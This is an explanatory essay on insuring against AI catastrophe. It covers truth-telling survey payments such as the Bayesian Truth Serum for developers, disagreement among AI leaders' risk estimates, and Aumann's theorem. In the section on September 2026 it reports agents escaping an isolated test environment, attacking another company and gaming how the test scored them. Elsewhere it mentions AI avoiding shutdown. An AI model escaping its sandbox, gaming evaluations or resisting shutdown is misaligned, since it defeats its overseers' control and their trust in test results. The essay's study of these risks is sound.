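# Honest disagreement about AI catastrophe and truth-telling payments for AI developers

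## The insurance proposal and the assumption behind it

Insurance against an AI catastrophe means that someone other than the AI system's developer agrees, for an advance fee, to cover the cost of very large harm from the system. These harms include pandemics that terrorists start with AI help, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over advanced systems, which some experts warn could end in human extinction. Private insurers can cover only part of this risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the classical tests of insurability, including whether the loss is random, whether its size has a limit, and whether both sides can accept the premium. A catastrophe with no upper limit on losses fails the size test, so several writers turn to the state for insurance.

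Liability law also works poorly in these cases. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it owes more than it owns, so victims who win in court cannot collect. In the extreme case, no court or victims would survive. Because bankruptcy limits what a developer can lose, it has too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

In 2024 Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed that the government indemnify AI developers against uninsurable catastrophes and charge them according to the risk they create. A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), covers large but bounded disasters that private insurers could still handle. Trout recommends that developers carry compulsory insurance for these disasters and be liable for them without proof of fault, up to a cap. The government would cover losses above the cap.

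### How the scheme works

Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power must take part, so the scheme covers only the largest systems. The government charges an indemnity fee for each training run, the long computation that turns data into a finished model, and the fee is higher for riskier runs. In return, the government takes over the developer's liability for a catastrophe. There may be nobody left to sue after a catastrophe, so the fee makes the developer pay for the risk while it can still reduce it.

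The scheme depends on the estimate of the risk. Insurers cannot estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past events, as they do with car accidents. Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers themselves, at regular intervals and base the fees on their answers. The fees would help pay for safety research, and public funds would supplement the projects to which developers chose to contribute.

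Trout proposes asking the developers, even though they pay the fee, because they know things nobody else does. A company may have run a dangerous-capability test and kept the result to itself, or may know that one of its safeguards fails more often than outsiders suppose. A fee that ignored this knowledge would be wrong in the cases that matter most. Trout also argues that a survey that draws on it would show developers more clearly which risks they have to reduce to lower their fee.

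A developer pays a lower fee if people believe its models are safe, so it has a reason to understate the risk in the survey. Trout recognizes this and proposes several safeguards. The government could raise the survey rewards until a developer earns more by answering honestly than it would save on the fee by lowballing. It could leave each developer's answer out of the calculation of that developer's own fee. It could also make sure that most respondents are independent of the industry, so that the companies cannot determine the result by themselves.

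The proposal relies mainly on leaving each developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee, which removes the direct gain from a low estimate. Without this exclusion, a low answer might cut a $400 million fee by 5%, and the reward for honesty would then have to be worth more than $20 million to a single respondent. Developers' answers still count towards their rivals' fees, however. A company could exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models to raise their fees, or the companies could give low estimates for one another so that they all pay less. The independent majority of respondents is meant to keep either tactic from changing the fees much.

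### Paying for honesty without knowing the answer

The usual way to reward a good forecaster is to wait for the outcome and then pay according to a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters earn the most on average by stating the probability they actually believe. For an AI catastrophe, the wait could take decades, and in the worst case no one would be left to make the payment.

Trout therefore turns to the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. It is a form of peer prediction, a group of methods that pay people by how well their reports predict the reports of others. Each respondent in a BTS survey answers the question and predicts how the other respondents will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents as a group predicted. Respondents also earn a separate reward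 for accurate predictions.

Paying for surprisingly common answers is meant to favour the truth because people treat their own opinion as a clue to everyone else's. An engineer who has seen a worrying test result, and now thinks the chance of a catastrophe is above 1%, has some reason to suspect that colleagues elsewhere have seen similar results and reached the same view. She will therefore expect "above 1%" to be more common than people who haven't seen such results predict, which would make it the answer that pays. An engineer with reassuring results will expect the same of "below 1%", so each expects to earn the most by saying what she thinks.

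This reasoning works only if respondents don't already know how the others tend to answer. Suppose the engineer and everyone else had read last month's survey and knew that 30% of respondents put the chance above 1%. They would learn almost nothing more about that share from their own opinions. All of them would predict roughly 30%, none could expect any answer to come as a surprise, and the reward for honesty would shrink towards zero. Trout warns of this in his fourth footnote, saying that respondents have to predict the others' answers from their private information and not from a recent survey. That condition is hard to meet if the survey runs regularly, and harder still if the government publishes the results that justify its fees.

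The reasoning also assumes that opinions differ *because* people have seen different things, an assumption that Trout's paper does not discuss. Otherwise, the engineer could not treat her opinion as a clue to what others have seen. Prelec's guarantee rests on a common prior, which means that all respondents would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. For some earlier peer-prediction methods, the organiser of the survey also had to know the common prior. BTS removes that requirement, but the respondents must still share the prior.

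### An optimist and a pessimist

A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. The *signal* is the private evidence the person then sees, such as an unpublished test result. The *posterior* is the person's probability after taking the signal into account. A *private prior* is one respondent's own prior, which may differ from everyone else's.

Take two people who consider the claim that a certain kind of AI system will cause a catastrophe. The optimist starts at 0.1%, the pessimist at 20%. Both then see the same test result, and both agree that such a result is four times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule tells them what to do with it. In terms of odds (the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false) the rule is a multiplication:

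posterior odds = prior odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

The optimist's odds were 1 to 999 and become 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. The pessimist's odds were 1 to 4 and become 4 to 4, or 50%.

Neither has made a mistake. They read the evidence in the same way and multiplied by the same number, yet the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to almost 50. More evidence of this kind would eventually bring them together, but slowly. The optimist would need five independent results of the same strength to get just past 50%, and by then the pessimist would be above 99%.

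The difference is large for a government that has to set a price. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a fee equal to the expected loss is about $400 million by the optimist's estimate, which is a business expense, and $50 billion by the pessimist's, which would stop most projects.

Suppose an administrator who believes in a common prior surveys the two and takes 20% to be everyone's starting point. He can easily explain the pessimist's 50%. To explain the optimist's 0.4%, he has to assume that the optimist has seen strongly reassuring evidence, about 62 times likelier if the danger is absent than if it is real. But the optimist has seen the same worrying test result as the pessimist, so the administrator has mistaken a low starting point for reassuring evidence.

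No administrator makes such inferences by hand in BTS, but its guarantee depends on the same assumption. So it matters whether differences like the one between 0.1% and 20% break the payment rule, meaning an honest respondent could earn more by giving another answer, or only leave the government with honest answers that disagree.

Even if the payments worked perfectly, the fee could still be too low, because a developer can honestly underestimate the danger. A developer that reports a risk of 0.4% may believe that figure, or it may privately believe 10% and want a lower fee or a looser regulator. The report looks identical in both cases. Trout's safeguards are aimed at strategic underreporting. They do nothing about honest optimism, nor should they if the purpose is to reward honesty, but if the danger is in fact greater than reported, the fee is too low either way.

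Trout's own case for compulsory insurance gives a reason to expect that many developers honestly believe the risks are low. In the companion paper, he argues that the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the risks, because the companies that see the least danger push ahead fastest. Economists call this pattern a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overvalued the prize. Trout's argument is theoretical, and he offers no measurement of the effect. But if he is right, a survey of leading developers would collect low estimates even from respondents who answered truthfully. Their beliefs might also be motivated, meaning that they hold them partly because it is in their interest to do so. A motivated belief can still be sincere, so a test that detects only lies would miss it.

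### What has become of the proposal

Trout does not appear to have published a revised version of the survey scheme. In his 2025 and 2026 writing, he puts more weight on private institutions and seeks the developers' knowledge in other ways.

One of these is an industry mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes that AI companies insure one another through a mutual. If they failed to, the government could require them to carry cover and press insurers to supply it through a joint underwriting company, a dedicated pool for risks that the ordinary market avoids. Trout also repeats the point about the winner's curse. He discloses that he now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but says he did the research before he joined. His longer paper,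 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), suggests that AI companies could occasionally lend engineers to a mutual, as the nuclear industry does. These engineers would share private knowledge with the people who set the premiums, without any payment rule for survey answers.

The case for leaving the pricing to insurers rests partly on a nuclear precedent. Trout reports that in the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious reactor incident every 400 reactor years, while the latest government report at the time estimated one every 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude. This is only one case, and nuclear technology changed far more slowly than AI does. Still, the two estimates differed by a factor of 50, and experience eventually showed which was closer.

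The government remains the last layer of cover in these plans. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reviews four ways to cover AI catastrophes: a mutual, catastrophe bonds, a special liability regime and a government backstop. Its model for the backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, under which private insurers pay first, the industry as a whole pays next and the government stands behind both. The outline does not include a survey of experts, and it leaves the full treatment to a future paper. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also recommends a layered federal backstop in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It recommends that Congress prepare the backstop in stages and collect data on AI incidents first, because nobody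 can calibrate such a backstop responsibly without loss data. Incident records will help with common failures but will be much less informative about a catastrophe that has never happened.

Catastrophe bonds might be an alternative to the survey, since a market would set the price. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that such a bond pays investors a high yield but absorbs losses if a predefined disaster occurs, and that the yield they demand reflects how likely they think the disaster is. Trout and colleagues doubt that the yield would reveal much about the risk from advanced AI, because developers know so much more than investors, and someone would still have to assess the risk before issuing the bond.

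Trout has returned to the survey problem in a newer project. On the page *Cristian Trout* at MATS, a programme that pairs research fellows with mentors, he seeks people to help design a federal backstop for AI disasters that cost more than about $10 billion. The technical version of the project is to design a mechanism for forecasting catastrophic risk, so that the government can charge premiums that match it. He calls this "the critical challenge to making a good backstop". He expects to build the mechanism by modifying prediction markets and peer prediction, and asks for applicants who have studied mechanism design at graduate level.

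## How far apart AI leaders are on catastrophe

A survey like the one Trout proposes would go to people whose public estimates differ by a factor of thousands. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Yann LeCun put the chance of doom below 0.01% when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. For a catastrophe that costs $100 billion, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $25 billion by Amodei's estimate and less than $10 million by LeCun's.

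However, the two men were answering different questions. Such differences explain some of the disagreement between AI leaders, but not all of it.

### What the leaders have said

People in the field call such a number a "P(doom)" (probability of doom), and lists of them circulate widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, includes a list that runs from LeCun's figure up to 99.9%. It gives a name and a number on each line, but not the date or the question asked. The table below adds what is known about each statement. The September 2026 entries and Sam Altman's 2015 words come from a Reuters round-up in TimesLIVE.

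| Who | When | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly"; no period |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 | No number | Superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | Above zero | A risk big enough to take seriously |
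| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Undated | 10–30% | Lists give neither the event nor the period |
| Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Above zero | A risk worth careful research |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | May 2011 | 5–50% | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | 2023 | Below 1% | "P(doom)" |
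| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | Less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | September 2026 | No number | Each company has reason enough to train its models safely |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia | September 2026 | 0% | The world ending in 2030 |

Legg gave his range in a 2011 written interview on the forum LessWrong, when nothing like today's systems existed, though it is sometimes dated 2025. Amodei's single figure comes from an interview with Axios, while lists usually show him at 10–25%. LeCun's two figures differ by a factor of 100. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the 2023 post with the higher one. In conversation both mean "negligible", but as upper limits on the fee for a $100 billion catastrophe, the higher figure allows $1 billion and the lower $10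 million.

Altman and Hassabis said only that the probability of catastrophe is "above zero", which is compatible with both Amodei's number and LeCun's. Zuckerberg's statement contains no probability, so anyone who counts him as an optimist about catastrophe is inferring that from his views on policy.

### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

"Doom" may mean that everyone dies, or that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave separate estimates for extinction and for a broader kind of failure in April 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction from building it at about 20%. A list that includes only the first number can make him look more than twice as worried as one that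 includes only the second.

The choice of event also matters for groups of forecasters. It changed their median estimates by a factor of four to six in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert there gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

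A risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. Someone who believes the danger is 0.3% every year should report a risk of about 1% by the end of 2030 and about 20% by 2100. Huang's 0% covers only the next few years, and Amodei's 25% has no end date, so the two numbers could differ a good deal without any contradiction.

Some estimates also depend on a condition. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives 50% on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. His unconditional estimate would be lower if he doubted that anyone will build it. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. A survey that did not specify which of these two kinds of estimate to give would collect a mixture of both.

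*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, and recommends reporting separate lower and upper figures instead of a single number. It compares AI risk to a die that you know has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If someone asks whether a star *could* come up, 4/6 is also reasonable. An optimist and a pessimist with the same information could therefore be quoting different ends of one range.

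Even so, definitions cannot account for the whole spread. Different wording can explain why one person says 10% and another says 40%, but it would have to differ greatly to explain 25% and 0.01%. If a narrower definition cut Amodei's 25% by a factor of six, about 4% would remain, roughly 400 times LeCun's later figure of 0.01%.

### The split of September 2026

AI leaders were reacting to the same public events in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for AI developers. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages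 and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to game it.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%.

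On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning of catastrophic damage to come. He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between the leading developers, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

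Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, saying each company has the incentive and ability to move at a safe pace by itself. Boston 25 News also quotes him as saying that companies face "significant liability" for harm. Huang thought that market forces were enough and that the industry needed no new laws. Asked about the warnings, he told CBS News there was a "0% chance that's going to be the end of the world", referring to 2030. He called scaring people irresponsible, and Financial Express reports that he suspects companies asking for a slowdown really want relief from existing liability laws.

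Both men therefore rely partly on liability, which is a serious argument when the harm is ordinary but a weak one when a catastrophe would leave the developer unable to pay the damages.

Their disagreement with Amodei is also mainly about policy. An executive who puts the risk at 10% could still oppose coordination because he expects rivals to cheat, while one who puts it at 1% could want to slow down because so much is at stake. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the opposing arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Two people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree on a moral premise, such as how much risk is worth taking for a great benefit. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, disagrees with Anthropic on a causal premise. He shares its aim of controlling AI but thinks that training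 a model on ideas about its own possible consciousness makes it harder to control.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairperson, suggested another reason for the split. He said American firms with "massive computing power" may perceive a kind of risk that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive. If he is right, some developers disagree because they have seen different evidence, and sharing test results would bring their views closer. The public statements cannot show whether he is right, because they give at most a leader's current estimate of the risk. None of the leaders in the table said what probability he had held before he saw his own company's unpublished results.

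Public statements also cannot establish what the speakers believe. Nvidia sells chips, and a slowdown would make buying them less urgent. Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-minded company, so alarm suits its reputation. The Chinese state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of using safety to hold back Chinese AI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as approaching potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own beyond 2026. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to reassure investors and to sound responsible. It also has to deal with a White House that does not want to lose ground to China.

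The pressure may even make worried people sound calm. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear elsewhere. This is one former employee's testimony, but if he is right, an observer cannot correct for self-interest by adjusting every statement in the same direction.

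### What surveys of researchers find

Researchers who answer a survey have fewer investors and politicians to think about, and they all receive set questions. The largest such survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has carried out four times. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey for which AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The average was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median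 of 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Disagreement on this scale is therefore common among researchers who do not run companies. In the 2023 round, 68% thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. A developer can likewise be enthusiastic about AI and still report a risk that would lead to a very large fee.

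The survey also shows that such answers are unstable. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The latest respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. A payment rule can reward someone for reporting a belief, but it's less clear what it rewards when the belief depends on how the question is phrased.

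The survey has other limitations. AI Impacts thinks it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to and have the private knowledge that Trout wants. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026. Results depend heavily on who responds, too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question, which the audience of a Harvard event answered beforehand. Those people chose to attend, so their average is not a reliable measure of public opinion. A government that let volunteers answer its risk survey would face the same problem.

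A smaller, more recent survey also found researchers divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 of them in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another third found it somewhat plausible, and 8% did not find it plausible at all. The researchers rated plausibility in words, so their answers cannot be turned into a fee.

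The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed experts on the pace of AI progress. One question asks them to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. A critic objected that respondents cannot reject all three, which could hide part of the disagreement the survey is supposed to measure.

Field used a survey to look for the reasons behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. The respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, their familiarity with technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Then they read one of four short texts and rated the statements again.

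Field found two clusters of beliefs. One group regards AI as a tool that its users can control, and tends to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other expects advanced AI to behave more like an agent with drives of its own, including self-preservation. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.57. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

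Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals would lead an advanced AI to seek the same things, such as resources and its own survival. Another field, "scalable oversight", studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of respondents who knew of it thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

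The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme on AI safety. The reading also changed opinions too little for Field to show a significant effect. Spending a few minutes on one text is a weak test of whether information closes the gap, but a much stronger test has been done.

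### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to work on their disagreement for eight weeks. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in a relevant field. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons for it. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers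 picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart typical experts are.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse of civilisation that kept annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The sceptics read an introduction to the case for concern, and most questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

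| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

Persuasion had little to do with the small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. This is evidence against Field's explanation, at least for these sceptics, who had read the arguments and discussed them at length without accepting them.

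The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

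This expected reduction weights each answer by how likely it is, so a discovery that might change many minds counts for little if both sides think it improbable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that a single question could hardly be expected to do much better, because people who knew of one that would settle most of their dispute would already disagree less.

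Individual participants found some questions informative. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned person starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. The estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, learning whether a different event happened might raise the estimate to 3.37% or lower it to 0.41%. But the two groups usually wanted to know different things, so evidence that answered one group's question would often not change the other group's estimates. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or seek power in harmful ways.

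The groups agreed on much more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

A broader definition of disaster brought the two groups only slightly closer at first. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. The medians were 30% and 40% over the next thousand years, for a wider set of outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The sceptics had spread the danger over centuries, while the concerned group placed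 most of it before 2100. A government could not rely on the closer thousand-year estimates to set an indemnity fee, because the fee covers training runs in the present.

Some sceptics found even their own estimates alarming. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response. That may be true of a decision to regulate, but a fee proportional to the risk would be 25 times larger in the second case.

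The two groups' estimates rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is very unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after the more intelligent humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. These are differences in priors, and they could persist even if the two groups shared a great deal of evidence.

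Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about which side the result favours. One said that if a long argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is strong evidence against the argument, particularly as those people had little to lose by changing their minds. But their records come mainly from questions about the next two years, and nobody has shown that the skill extends to 2100. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely more on theory, so the concerned group's style of argument may come from the position it was defending.

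One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, though deference to peers could also play a part. This matters for the Bayesian Truth Serum because a respondent who hears what colleagues think may revise the opinion the survey was meant to collect independently.

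Most of the study's short-term questions won't be answered until 2030. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the real-world demonstrations the sceptics had asked for than anything they had in 2023. It would not by itself settle the METR question, because breaking into another company's systems does not show that a model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The Institute does not appear to have published new estimates from the same 22 people since the attack.

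## Whether people with the same evidence can honestly disagree

After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study still disagreed widely, although they knew each other's estimates and reasons. Under a famous result in game theory, rational people who share a prior cannot knowingly disagree, so either the participants had different priors or they failed to meet some other condition of the result.

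### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree*, by the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), proves that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have different private information. The posteriors are common knowledge if both people know both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

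People can reach that state by announcing their estimates in turn. Suppose someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and Ann and Ben estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both know these rules. The card is a 1.

Ann knows that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3. Ben knows that it is between 1 and 4, so he says 1/2. Ann says 1/3 again, which lets Ben rule out the 4. If the card were a 4, Ann would have started with the group 4–6, ruled out the 5 and the 6 after hearing Ben's answer, become certain, and said 1. Ben now says 1/3 too.

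The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such exchanges eventually end in agreement. The reason is easiest to see at the end of the game, when it is public knowledge that the card is a 1, 2 or 3. Ann's estimate would be the same whichever of these it was, so someone who shared her prior but knew only the public facts would give the same estimate. The same is true of Ben's estimate, so if Ann and Ben share a prior, their estimates must match.

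In an example from *Agreeing to disagree politically*, two people privately flip the same coin ten times each and then announce the chance that the next toss will be heads. Suppose Ann gets eight heads, Ben gets three, and both started with the same prior, treating every possible bias as equally likely. Ann announces 75%. Ben works out that she must have seen eight heads, adds his own three and announces 55%. Ann then works out Ben's result and moves to 55% too.

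Now suppose that Ben began by believing the coin is fair as strongly as if he had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. After seeing the same twenty tosses as Ann, he says 51%, while she still says 55%. They still disagree, even though each knows everything the other has seen and where the other started.

### Whether everyone should have the same prior

Aumann and the economist John Harsanyi both held that rational people should share a prior. The usual argument is that beliefs should depend on what a person knows, not on who the person is. It would be disturbing if one of two honest jurors with the same information voted to convict because of a personal trait unrelated to the crime. Another argument is that evidence rarely settles a question completely, so if any prior were allowed, a person could defend almost any belief as rational.

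Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists allow people to have different tastes but not different probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. He also uses Aumann's theorem to argue against the assumption that people share a prior. The theorem implies that such people could never publicly disagree, but apparently rational people do so all the time.

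Faruk Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, doubts that the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. A prior makes sense if everybody once had the same information, but often there was no such time. For example, nobody can identify a time when the heads of the AI companies all knew the same things about AI, before they collected their private evidence. In such cases people have only their present beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs, and a theorist constructs the "prior" from them afterwards.

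Aumann replied to Gul in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes the central sentence of the reply, where Aumann explains the common prior assumption as the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". On this reading, the assumption is a standard for present beliefs and requires no shared past. This partly answers Gul, but it gives Morris no reason to accept the standard.

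Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, interpret the common prior assumption using only people's present beliefs. They discuss an example of Gul's in which one person knows whether it is raining and the other does not. The two do not publicly disagree about any event, but they do disagree about the value of a payoff that Bonanno and Nehring construct. One expects it to be worth 0.11 and the other 0.12, and both know this. Each would therefore expect to profit from trading with the other at a price of 0.115, which could not happen if they shared a prior.

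A bet can therefore reveal different priors. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 25% would both want to bet at odds that imply 5%. If both still want to bet after learning how eager the other is, and both are rational, they probably don't share a prior. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* shows that slightly different priors allow only small expected gains from such bets, so a large gap between openly known estimates requires a large difference in priors. Bets on human extinction are hard to use for this purpose, because nobody could collect if it happened.

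### The charge of dishonesty

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people break the standards of rationality that they apply to others. In this sense, a person can be dishonest while believing everything he says. Many people would conclude that the sceptics and the concerned group simply had different priors, but Cowen and Hanson think this explanation excuses people too easily.

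The argument begins with how people behave in a dispute. Suppose John thinks a car is six years old and Mary then says three. If they were rational and shared a prior, Mary could not predict whether John's next estimate would be above or below three, because he would already have taken her opinion fully into account. In practice she can be fairly sure it will be above three. The AI sceptics were just as predictable, because a typical sceptic who heard a partner say 20% would again give a far lower figure.

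Cowen and Hanson then ask what kind of prior could produce so many disputes. People could be born believing that they reason better than others, although DNA has far too little room to give them a detailed opinion on every topic. Mood and the way they first heard about a topic would then lead them to different opinions, and each person would trust his own. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

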